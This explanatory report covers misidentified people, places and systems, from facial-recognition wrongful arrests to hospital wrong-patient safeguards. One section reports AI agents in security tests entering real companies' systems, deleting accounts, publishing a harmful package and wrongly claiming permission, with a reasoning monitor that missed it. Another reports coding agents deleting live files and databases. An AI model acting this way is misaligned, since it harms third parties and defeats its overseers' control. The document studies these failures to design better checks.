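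The school's principal wrote to families that the district's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming there was no weapon. The principal, apparently unaware of the cancellation, reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. The county police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had.

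This system misidentified an object, but an agent that misidentifies a person could fail in the same way. If an agent sends payroll a bonus request for the wrong Sarah and a manager then rejects it, the rejection has to reach payroll before the money goes out. It is safest for payroll to wait for approval, because a lost message then delays a payment instead of letting a wrong one through.

### Known wrongful arrests and the missing denominator

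Dillon's lawyers count 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on an incorrect face match. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports a total of over a dozen.

The count depends on which cases qualify. The complaint does not describe Alain Vizcay Osorio's arrest over the Kentucky cheque or the case of Jason Killinger, who sued a Reno officer after a casino's software misidentified him as a man the casino had barred (*Killinger v. Jager, Complaint* (2026)). A strict count of police searches would exclude Killinger's case because a business ran the search.

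Cases can also take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident, in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. Someone who pleads guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail, or who has no bank records to prove an alibi, may never be counted.

Calculating an error rate from the 15 known wrongful arrests requires the total number of arrests that followed a face match. The known errors would be 1% of 1,500 arrests, but 0.01% of 150,000. No national register records these arrests, and officers sometimes leave the software out of their paperwork, as happened in Osorio's case. In 2022, at least 196 agencies had access to the Florida database alone.

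Even a complete register of arrests would not show how often reviewers catch a false match, because a match they reject seldom leads to an arrest or a lawsuit. West Fargo's decision not to charge anyone became widely known only because Fargo's police made the opposite decision. The lawsuits show that a detective, a prosecutor and a judge can all miss the same false match. To measure how often reviewers fail, researchers need cases where they already know whether the match is correct.

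### How well people compare strangers' faces

Most people recognise a friend in a blurry photograph, which may lead them to overestimate how well they can compare two pictures of a stranger. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs on identity cards. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In another test, they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to how long they had been in the job.

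Comparing faces is harder after a computer search, because the software has already removed everyone who looks clearly different. White, Dunn and colleagues tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015) by giving people lists of candidates that software had picked from a large file of passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students.

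Specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better than the other groups. That fits the figure in Dillon's complaint, where professional examiners' average error rate on simulated searches is about 30%. Training and selection therefore seem to help, but an organisation that relied on even these specialists would still make many mistakes. The detective in Fargo did much the same task, though he could also look at the suspect's build and hair.

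### How a suggestion shifts a reviewer's judgement

Reviewers in these cases also knew what the software had concluded. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked more than 300 volunteers to rate how likely it was that pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers were shown an earlier verdict of "same" or "different", supposedly from a computer or another person.

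The labels moved the volunteers' ratings by a full step on the response scale by changing how much resemblance the volunteers required before calling two faces a match. Volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as they had without labels, so they were still looking at the faces. Telling reviewers to concentrate harder may therefore do little, since a reviewer can study both faces closely and still require too little resemblance.

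Verdicts attributed to a computer and to a person influenced volunteers about equally, even though the volunteers said they trusted people less at this task. A second human reviewer who knows the first one's conclusion can be influenced in the same way. Any rule that requires two people to confirm a match, such as the EU's rule on biometric identification, has this weakness unless the two judge separately. In the Mayfield fingerprint case, other FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert all confirmed the first examiner's mistaken match.

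Professionals also follow wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Part of each drop could reflect differences between the scans, but experience reduced the problem without removing it.

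People miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare, even without a suggested answer. Papesh and Goldinger found this in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected* (2014), which compared sessions in which half of the face pairs showed two different people with sessions in which only a tenth did. The effect remained when participants could correct their first answer, were asked how certain they were, or were offered a second look.

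That result suggests that an "Are you sure?" prompt will do little good, because the reviewer just makes the same judgement twice. It also helps explain why people miss errors. Badly designed prompts and the rarity of wrong matches both seem to matter, since a label biases the reviewer and a long run of correct matches makes a wrong one easier to miss. However, most of these experiments used faces, and a manager who knows both Sarahs has information that a stranger comparing photographs lacks.

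### How often users approve an agent's requests

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. The company gave this as a reason to automate some of the decisions, because people who repeatedly click "approve" tend to stop paying attention.

Users who approve 93% of requests are not necessarily careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which name the wrong target. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%. Users who approve 93% reject 70, which could include all ten mistakes, or none of them if users rejected requests for other reasons, such as a change of mind.

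| | Reviewer who catches every wrong target | Reviewer who catches none |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong targets rejected** | 10 | 0 |
| **Other requests rejected** | 60 | 70 |
| **Approval rate** | 93% | 93% |

The useful figure would be the share of wrong requests that users approve, which a company could measure by planting some.

Experienced users often stop reviewing each request. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new Claude Code users approved all requests automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with long experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

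Having a person watch the agent can work well for code, where a bad edit often causes a visible failure and the programmer can restore the old version. It protects much less against a payment to someone who has the same name as the intended recipient, because the payment looks normal on the screen.

### What helps a reviewer catch the error

Asking reviewers for approval less often should help them catch wrong matches if the software skips requests for actions that are almost certainly correct. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it cut permission requests by 84% in its own use of Claude Code by confining the agent to certain folders and network connections, within which it could act without asking.

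Showing users fewer requests can also make the wrong ones less rare. If one request in 500 names the wrong target and software safely clears 490 of the others, the user sees ten requests, one of them wrong. That is a large improvement, but Papesh and Goldinger's participants still missed many mismatches at that rate. The benefit disappears if the software also clears the wrong request, as it might when the agent is confident about the wrong Sarah. Similarly, confining an agent to one folder doesn't stop it from deleting the wrong file there.

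Showing rival candidates gives the reviewer something to compare, but the way software presents them can affect the reviewer's decision. For *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror and colleagues slipped 3,680 candidate lists into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied the position of the true match. Examiners made more false identifications near the top of a list, even when the correct print was further down. An approval screen could therefore show candidates in random order and hide the scores until the reviewer has chosen.

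Seeing other candidate matches helps a reviewer most when the reviewer also sees facts that tell the candidates apart. The passport experiments suggest that a row of similar strangers' faces mainly gives the reviewer more chances to pick a lookalike. O'Connell would have learned something from a list of the other high-scoring candidates, but more from a note of which ones lived near Jacksonville Beach.

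Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the machine's answer addresses the bias more directly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested 199 people on choices about the ingredients of meals, with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. One group had to decide for themselves before they saw its advice. Others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Taken together, these groups followed bad advice less often than people who were simply shown the advice with an explanation. They still followed it sometimes, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

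A detective could do something similar by writing down the suspect's build, tattoos and scars from the footage before seeing any candidate. If Lipps's complaint is right about the tattoos, such a note would have recorded a difference before anyone had a reason to overlook it. Someone else could then compare the note with the candidate.

When a manager approves a bonus for Sarah, the software could have him enter her branch before it displays the agent's choice. If he types "Bristol" and the agent has picked the Sarah in Leeds, the software can block the payment without relying on him to notice the error.

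## What went wrong when the place was misidentified

Mistakes about places are often easier to check than mistakes about people, because streets have signs and houses have numbers. But someone still has to look before acting, and some mistakes about places can't be found by reading a sign.

### The wrong house in Atlanta

Before dawn on 18 October 2017, an FBI team set out to raid the home of a wanted drug dealer at 3741 Landau Lane in Atlanta. The agents instead broke into 3756 Denville Trace, according to the Institute for Justice, which represents the family who lived there. They smashed in the front door, set off a flashbang grenade and pointed guns at Trina Martin, her partner Toi Cliatt and her seven-year-old son.

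Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the team leader later said his personal GPS device had led him to the wrong address. If so, he started with the right address, and the error arose when the team assumed that the device had taken them to the right house.

The two addresses have different numbers and different street names, so a look at the street sign or the house number should have exposed the mistake in seconds. Either would also have been a check independent of the GPS device. Instead, the agents realised they were in the wrong house after handcuffing and questioning Cliatt, according to *Martin v. United States*, an encyclopaedia article on the case. They apologised and left for the right one.

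The family sued the federal government, but the lower courts dismissed the case, and the appeals court treated the raid as an honest mistake. In June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously let the suit continue. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) explains that the family is suing under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people seek compensation for injuries that federal employees cause in their work.

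The Court sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether the family should win, and held that an exception for officials' discretionary decisions could still apply, according to Ballotpedia's *Martin v. United States (2025)*. If judges decide that checking a house number is a matter of discretion, the family may get nothing. It had already taken more than seven and a half years to establish that the suit could continue.

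The team leader threw the GPS device away before anyone could analyse it, according to the Institute for Justice's *Unanimous Supreme Court Victory! For Victims Of FBI Wrong-House Raid* (2025). This makes it hard to establish whether the device failed or someone typed in the wrong address. An agent that sends people to places should therefore record both the address it received and the position it sent them to.

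### A phone somewhere in Denver

In January 2022, Denver police raided the home of Ruby Johnson, a 77-year-old woman. They went to the exact address on their warrant, so checking the house number would not have prevented the raid. Someone had stolen a truck containing several guns and an old iPhone, and the owner traced the phone with Apple's Find My app. The app pointed to Johnson's home, but it also drew a circle around the area where the phone might be. According to the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, which represented Johnson, the circle covered parts of at least six properties.

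A detective used the app's result to get a warrant for Johnson's house alone. An armed team searched it and found nothing. The detective had reduced the app's circle to a single address, much as reverse geocoding software can do with a 911 caller's position.

If the phone was equally likely to be in any of six properties, the chance that it was in Johnson's was about 17%, far too low to justify an armed raid. The police could have looked for evidence that didn't depend on the app, such as the stolen truck nearby or a connection between Johnson and the theft.

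In March 2024, a jury awarded Johnson $3.76 million in damages against two officers. She had sued under a 2020 Colorado law that lets people sue individual officers for violating their rights under the state constitution. The verdict came just over two years after the raid, while the family in Atlanta was still trying to establish its right to sue.

### The farm at the default location

Precise coordinates can contain almost no information about where something is. The company MaxMind sells a database that estimates the location of internet addresses. For many American addresses, MaxMind knew only the country, but the database still gave the coordinates of a point the company had chosen near the middle of the United States, at 38° north and 97° west.

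That point was on a farm near Potwin, Kansas. In 2016, the journalist Kashmir Hill reported in *Fusion* that the database placed more than 600 million internet addresses there. For years, people who had traced a fraud or a missing person to one of those addresses accused the farm's residents or turned up at the door. The visitors included police officers, federal agents and ambulance crews.

The visitors mistook placeholder coordinates for a measured location. A label such as "country only" or a count of the unrelated addresses sharing that point would have warned them. A house number would not have helped, because they had reached the coordinates they were given.

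Each visitor could discover the mistake on arrival, but the database stayed the same, so the next investigator made the same mistake. Correcting one case prevents new errors only if somebody reports the mistake to whoever maintains the database and that person corrects the record.

After Hill asked about the farm, MaxMind moved the default point to the middle of a lake. This should keep strangers away from the residents, but a program that looks up an unknown address would still receive a precise location, and any crew it dispatched would go to the lake. The farm's tenants sued MaxMind later that year.

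### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. The Associated Press report *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war against Iran. HuffPost Greece reports that 168 schoolgirls were killed (Sgourdou, 2026), while *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives a toll of more than 170 people.

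Sgourdou, citing a CNN investigation, reports that American military personnel had ignored warnings about old data in a target database. If an old record led to the strike, the missile may have hit the point its planners chose, in which case a more accurate weapon would have made no difference. Somebody needed to check the record against recent evidence of how people were using the site, and the warnings were a reason to do so.

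These findings concern old data and ignored warnings. They do not establish whether AI played any part in choosing the target, and an old record can mislead human planners even without AI.

The official account remains incomplete. Outlook India's *US Strike On Iran School In Minab* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released its investigation by July and that key facts were still in dispute. Sputnik, also citing CNN, reported that month that the military had put off the final phase of the investigation for months. In September, *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reported that people involved in the investigation said US officials had known within hours that their own forces were responsible.

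### Real systems taken for part of an exercise

An agent can also mistake one computer system for another. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four security tests in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

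Anthropic found in its September assessment that none of the instructions listed which systems the model was allowed to enter. The models also ran without the security safeguards of Anthropic's released products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these tests from an incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

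The test of Claude Opus 4.7 is the case most like emailing the wrong Alex, because the model confused two companies with nearly identical names. Its task was to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After failing for most of the session, it searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business instead. It downloaded the business's user data and deleted an account, and it stopped only when the system no longer responded. The same thing happened in four separate runs.

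Opus 4.7 recognised the business was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the names matched and the exercise network could reach it. When Anthropic paused the run at various points and asked whether it had permission, the model said yes in 75% of cases. When then asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

Anthropic also reran the decision with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 acted against the real site in about 69% of unaltered reruns, and in 67% when it also saw a registration record for an established business. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and most of those actions were limited to reading information. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The registration record made almost no difference because the model had already accepted that the business existed. It needed evidence about whether this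 was the business it was supposed to enter.

Claude Mythos 5 usually described the real internet as a simulation. It published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. It then entered a security company's live database. An unreleased research model at Anthropic also concluded it was inside a replica of the internet, and broke into neighbouring systems that it took for other contestants' targets.

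To test whether the signs were really ambiguous, Anthropic showed separate copies of both models the outputs from these runs one at a time.

| Model | Outputs judged real when shown separately | Outputs judged real during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% |
| Research model | 66% | 31% |

The two rows are not strictly comparable because the figures for the research model cover only a period when it was investigating whether the internet was real. Both models could recognise most of the evidence, but they interpreted it differently in the middle of a task. Once Mythos 5 had decided where it was, even contrary evidence seemed to it consistent with that conclusion. For example, it treated the security scanners that installed its package as scripted parts of the exercise.

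When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, extra signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. When a message explicitly stated that the machine was on the public internet, the model abandoned that route every time, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

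Reminders to stay within the named systems lost much of their effect within three turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An instruction given at the start of a day-long task may therefore have little effect by the time the agent chooses a new target.

Mythos 5 may not have been genuinely mistaken. In July, Anthropic suggested that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said it believed. Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers to follow-up questions, and it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was described as private, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in favour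 of continuing and were reckless about the possible harm. If that is right, better labels on systems would help less than if the models had been mistaken.

Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it too missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the systems were simulated. Looking up who owned the systems would have given the monitor independent evidence.

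Two of the four models could no longer reach their original targets. The research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. Both models then searched for their targets among systems that did not include them.

The Opus 4.6 version tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. The research model had no clear way to give up. When Anthropic reran that model's test with a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. In the original run, the research model stopped after recognising a real company's name, but this was lucky, because it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from that point.

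Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test, but not well enough to rely on. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right in this case, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on a real network.

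The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which left plenty of time for a person to intervene, but apparently nobody noticed. Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 past runs. It found the fourth in August, although the run dated from January. The public repository removed Mythos 5's package within an hour. Anthropic has since notified the organisations affected and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

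### Live files taken for copies

In September 2026, a developer reported that a coding agent had made the opposite mistake and treated live files as disposable. The developer had asked Claude Code to repair isolated copies of software for analysing stock-options data. While rebuilding a test environment, the agent came across Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. It followed them into the live project, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

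The agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, along with the version history a programmer would normally use to restore them. Nobody has independently verified the account, according to AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users*. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* says the developer has since removed the original post.

If the account is right, the agent had permission to delete the copies and started in the right folder, but it did not check where each link led before deleting the files behind it. Confining the agent to a folder would have helped only if the software enforcing that limit checked each file's real location, because a file reached through a junction can appear to be inside the permitted folder when it is stored elsewhere.

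An agent can also confuse a copy with the original when no link is involved. In July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his home folder. In an account of such deletions reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux explained that the model typically tries to make the computer's shorthand for the home folder refer to a temporary folder, then deletes the real home folder by mistake. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access and turned off the protections that confine it.

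In another case that month, the wrong target came from the project's own settings. Software engineer Bruno Lemos asked an agent for sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests, and their clean-up step erased the table of users in the live database. The AI Incident Database reports that the live database's address was listed as the test database's. As with the old target record in Minab, checking that the agent had used the listed address would not have caught the error.

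*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and concluded that agents have limited information about how their actions affect a file system. Like the known wrongful arrests, these reports can't be used to calculate an error rate.

### Time to stop

A person watching an agent can prevent a mistake only by noticing it, understanding it and stopping the agent before it finishes. The three deletions below left very little time to do so.

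| What the agent was supposed to work on | Time taken | What it deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A test environment at PocketOS, which serves car-rental firms | 9 seconds | The live database and its backups |
| One outdated working copy of some code | 30 seconds | 29 active working copies |
| Isolated copies of stock-options software | 103 seconds | 48,218 live files and the project's history |

*Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) describes the first case, and *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) describes the second.

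Suppose a user needs 20 seconds to notice a problem, work out what is happening and stop the agent. At PocketOS, the deletion would have finished 11 seconds before that. In the stock-options case, the agent deleted about 468 files a second on average, so it would have deleted about 9,400 by then. Even a user who reacted in two seconds would have lost more than 900. Shumer stopped his agent, but only after it had deleted a good deal.

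Asking for approval before the command starts removes the time pressure, but the request has to show what the command will delete. Gaubert had asked the agent to remove one outdated copy, then approved, without much scrutiny, its suggestion to clean up. A request that listed all 29 active copies would have given him a better chance of noticing the mistake. For the stock-options software, a list of 48,218 files would have been useless, but a warning that some were outside the test folder could have been enough.

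Several of these deletions could be reversed, often because another company was able to help. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* reports that Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, helped recover the data. According to Fortune (2026), engineer Alexey Grigorev's agent erased a live website after a setup mistake on a new laptop, and he restored years of course data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff. The stock-options developer apparently had no copy on another machine. The project's history was stored alongside the live files, so the same mistake damaged both.

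## Which checks have been shown to work, and what they cost

Hospitals were taking irreversible actions on the wrong patients long before AI agents could make similar mistakes. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who lost a healthy kidney because he had the same name as a patient due to have one removed. Hospital doctors now usually order drugs, scans and blood tests by picking a patient from a list on a screen, much as an AI agent picks a name from a staff directory. They place so many orders that researchers can measure whether a check reduces mistakes.

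### Retyping the patient's details

A doctor who orders a drug for the wrong patient often notices within minutes, cancels the order and places it again for the right one. Researchers can search a hospital's records for this pattern, counting an order as a probable mistake if the doctor cancels it within ten minutes and places it for a different patient within the next ten (Columbia University, *Our Impact*). In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) investigated 223 of these events and confirmed that 170, or 76%, were mix-ups. Using this method, they estimated that staff at four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year at an average hospital.

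The count leaves out mistakes that nobody notices within ten minutes, which are the ones most likely to hurt a patient. Researchers generally assume that noticed and unnoticed mistakes have the same causes, so a check that reduces one kind should reduce the other. The assumption seems reasonable when a doctor clicks on the wrong row, but less so when a doctor misremembers which patient needs the drug.

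Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 doctors and other staff to three groups and compared about 900,000 ordering sessions. One group ordered as usual. Another saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click to confirm them. The third had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. Clicking cut the odds of a counted mistake by 16% (margin of error 2% to 28%), and typing cut them by 40% (29% to 50%).

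The true effect of retyping may be larger, because about a quarter of the counted events were not mix-ups. If retyping had no effect on those, it prevented roughly half of the real mix-ups.

Most approval prompts for AI agents resemble the weaker check, because they display a name and require a click. Retyping probably works better because the doctor has to supply details from memory, and the software can compare them with the record. An agent can't get the same benefit by copying details from the record it picked, so the person who made the request has to supply them.

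A hospital in the Bronx tried a similar check in its emergency department, asking staff to type the patient's initials and year of birth. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that the number of mistakes counted fell by 35% over eight weeks, from about six a week to four. With so few events, chance could account for much of the fall. Staff said the prompt often made them realise they had the wrong patient before they typed anything, so part of the benefit may come from the pause itself.

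*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) tested a check close to a plain pause. Doctors in five emergency departments had to confirm the patient's identity after a compulsory 2.5-second wait. Counted wrong-patient orders fell by 30% immediately and were still 24.8% below the old rate two years later. The study did not assign doctors at random, but the result is encouraging for supporters of human approval because the prompt lost only a small part of its effect, even though doctors must have seen it thousands of times.

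### Photographs, clearer names and barcodes

A patient's photograph can alert a doctor that the wrong record is open, without interrupting anyone. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied 2.6 million orders in a Boston emergency department, where the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the screen if the hospital had one. They counted 133 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 with a photograph and 186 without, or 28% fewer with a photograph. After they adjusted for differences between patients and staff, the odds of a mistake were 43% lower with a photograph. The equipment cost less than $1,600.

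In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found that the odds of a mistake at a group of children's hospitals were 40% lower when the record had a photograph. But in both studies, patients with photographs differed from those without. In Boston, only about 8% of the most urgent visits had a photograph, compared with about 26% of all visits. At the children's hospitals, Black and Hispanic patients were less likely to have one, so the protection was also unequal.

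A randomised trial has since supported these findings. According to Columbia University's *Evaluating the Impact of Patient Photographs for Preventing Wrong-Patient Errors*, staff saw a photograph at the top of the screen, in a pop-up they had to click, in both places, or not at all. *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, from the US government's health research agency, AHRQ, reports that all three displays significantly reduced wrong-patient orders. Adding the pop-up to the photograph at the top of the screen brought no significant further reduction.

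Hospitals can also make patients' names easier to tell apart. Newborns often have no first name yet, so an intensive care unit may list Babygirl Jackson, Babygirl Johnson and Babygirl Jones together. Columbia University reports that the odds of a recorded mistake fell by 36% after a 50-bed unit switched to names that include the mother's first name, such as Wendysgirl Jackson. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time. A company could just as easily list two employees who share a name as "Sarah Lewis (Leeds)" and "Sarah Lewis (Bristol)", which would help both the agent and whoever approves its work.

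Barcodes on wristbands link a patient's record to the person in the bed. Weatherford and colleagues cite an analysis in which blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name were less than a third as common at hospitals with electronic identification as at those without it. But a nurse can defeat the system by scanning a spare copy of the wristband away from the bedside, because the scan then only compares the record with a copy of itself. An AI agent has the same problem if it checks an account number from payroll against a system that imported the number from payroll.

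*Reduction in Hospital-Wide Clinical Laboratory Specimen Identification Errors following Process Interventions* found that the share of samples with identification errors at another hospital fell from 0.0511% to 0.0015% over ten years. The hospital introduced stricter rules on which samples its laboratory would accept, then several electronic identification systems. This suggests that a determined organisation can nearly eliminate such errors, although how much each measure contributed is unknown.

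Limiting doctors to one open patient record at a time did not reduce wrong-patient orders in a randomized trial. American guidance from 2016 had advised hospitals to set this limit, on the theory that switching between records caused mix-ups. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019) randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of one record or four. Wrong-patient orders occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions with the one-record limit and 88.0 with the four-record limit. The trial could have missed a small benefit, because clinicians who were allowed four records mostly kept only one open anyway. Weatherford and colleagues report that some clinicians got around such limits by borrowing a colleague's login, which created a new danger. The revised guidance drops the advice.

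### Checking the name on a bank account

None of these hospital checks would help if a clerk had typed a colleague's bank details into Sarah Lewis's payroll file, but a check used by British banks probably would. When someone sets up a new payee, the bank compares the name they enter with the name on the receiving account and reports a match, a close match or no match. This check doesn't rely on the payroll file, because the bank that holds the account has its own record of whose it is.

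The same check would let through a payment to the wrong Sarah Lewis, because the account does belong to someone with that name. It also would not catch a correct payee chosen for the wrong payment.

Britain's Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce the check in 2020. The regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) measured misdirected payments of the kinds the check can catch, such as those with a mistyped account number, as a share of all payments. This share began to fall when the first banks introduced the check, fell further as more joined, and levelled off at the end of the year. The timing is consistent with the check reducing these errors, but the size of the effect is uncertain because banks joined at different times and the regulator had no comparison group.

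The regulator gave several reasons why misdirected payments did not fall further. Banks could not run the check in about 10–15% of cases. Some customers received a "no match" warning and paid anyway. Banks check a payee only when a customer adds it or changes its details, so they miss mistakes in details that were already saved. Mistakes of the kind the check can catch also made up only about a quarter of all misdirected payments in late 2020.

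An agent could do better than the customers who ignored the warning if software outside the agent blocked the payment after a "no match" until a person had resolved the mismatch. This would also block some correct payments, such as one to an employee whose account is still in her maiden name.

According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*, more than 320 organisations now take part in the check, which is run over two million times a day and covers more than 99% of payments through Faster Payments, the main British system for quick transfers.

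The European Union has had a similar rule since October 2025. Banks must complete the check within five seconds for both instant and ordinary euro transfers, according to the consultancy RedCompass Labs. Projective Group's *Instant Payments after the IPR Deadline* (2026) lists fewer misdirected payments among the rule's aims. Luxembourg's bankers' association, ABBL, reported in *Payments* (2025) that the first weeks had gone largely well and advised customers to update their lists of payees. These early accounts show that banks can run the check quickly across many countries, but they don't establish whether fewer payments are now misdirected.

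Such checks cause customers some delay and inconvenience. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that stronger British controls against scams seem to have made some payments more awkward, but it found limited evidence of serious harm to consumers or businesses. Those controls go well beyond checking names, so the name check alone presumably causes less inconvenience.

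### Confirming an address with a caller

Emergency call-takers commonly ask callers to repeat the address. This practice is based more on common sense than on trials, but the hospital results suggest that it is better than reading the address back and waiting for a "yes". Asking the caller to repeat the address is closer to retyping, while reading it back is like the one-click alert, and a frightened caller may agree to whatever they hear.

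Repeating an address may not correct an error, because software that has transcribed "fifteen Mill Lane" as "fifty" may make the same mistake the second time. It could instead ask for the digits one at a time, or for the nearest junction. The junction also helps with duplicate street names, another common problem, as when two towns in the same county each have a Mill Lane.

A caller who is mistaken about where she is will give the same wrong address when asked to repeat it. If the mistake is too small to detect from the phone's position, the call-taker could ask her to read the number on the door or describe what is opposite.

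### How checks combine

No single check here catches everything, so an organisation will want to use several. How much an extra check adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the others. For two checks, A and B:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed).

Suppose each misses 10% of wrong targets.

| How the checks are related | Share of A's misses that B also misses | Errors that pass both |
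|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1% |
| Partly overlapping | 50% | 5% |
| Both read the same record and make the same comparison | 100% | 10% |

Adding more checks of the same record soon stops helping. If wrong bank details in the payroll file cause eight out of 100 misdirected payments, checks that rely on the file will miss those eight, no matter how many the company adds. One telephone call to each employee would probably catch most of them.

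The photograph trial may be a real example of overlap. The pop-up and the top of the screen showed the same doctor the same picture, and showing it in both places was not significantly better than showing it only at the top.

An organisation can plant errors to test whether two checks miss the same ones. Suppose it plants 1,000 wrong targets, and checks A and B each miss 100. If the checks are independent, B should miss about ten of the 100 that A missed. If B misses 60 of them, the two checks share a weakness and the organisation should replace one of them.

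Each new check also stops some correct actions. If one check stops 5% of good payments, two independent checks stop nearly 10% and five stop about 23%. Overlapping checks stop fewer because they tend to stop the same payments. But several independent checks can easily become so annoying that people look for a way around them, as doctors did with the limit on open records.

### When a check is worth its cost

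A check is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs in time and wrongly stopped actions:

q × r × H > c + (1 − q) × s × D.

q is the chance that the target is wrong, r is the share of wrong targets the check catches, and H is the harm from acting on one. On the other side, c is the cost of running the check, s is the share of correct actions it stops, and D is the harm from stopping one. This sum helps decide whether to install a check, and the threshold L / (L + B) whether to act on a particular match.

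The hospital trials provide real values for some of these. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that Adelman's retyping check took 6.6 seconds per session. The Bronx version took 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 for staff who were used to it. In the trial of open records, clinicians' error rates varied widely between parts of the hospital. If retyping takes 6.6 seconds and prevents 40% of mistakes everywhere, the staff time used per counted mistake prevented is as follows.

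| Setting | Sessions with a counted mistake, per 100,000 | Staff time per mistake prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient wards | 185 | 2.5 hours |
| Emergency department | 161 | 2.8 hours |
| Outpatient clinics | 8 | 56 hours |

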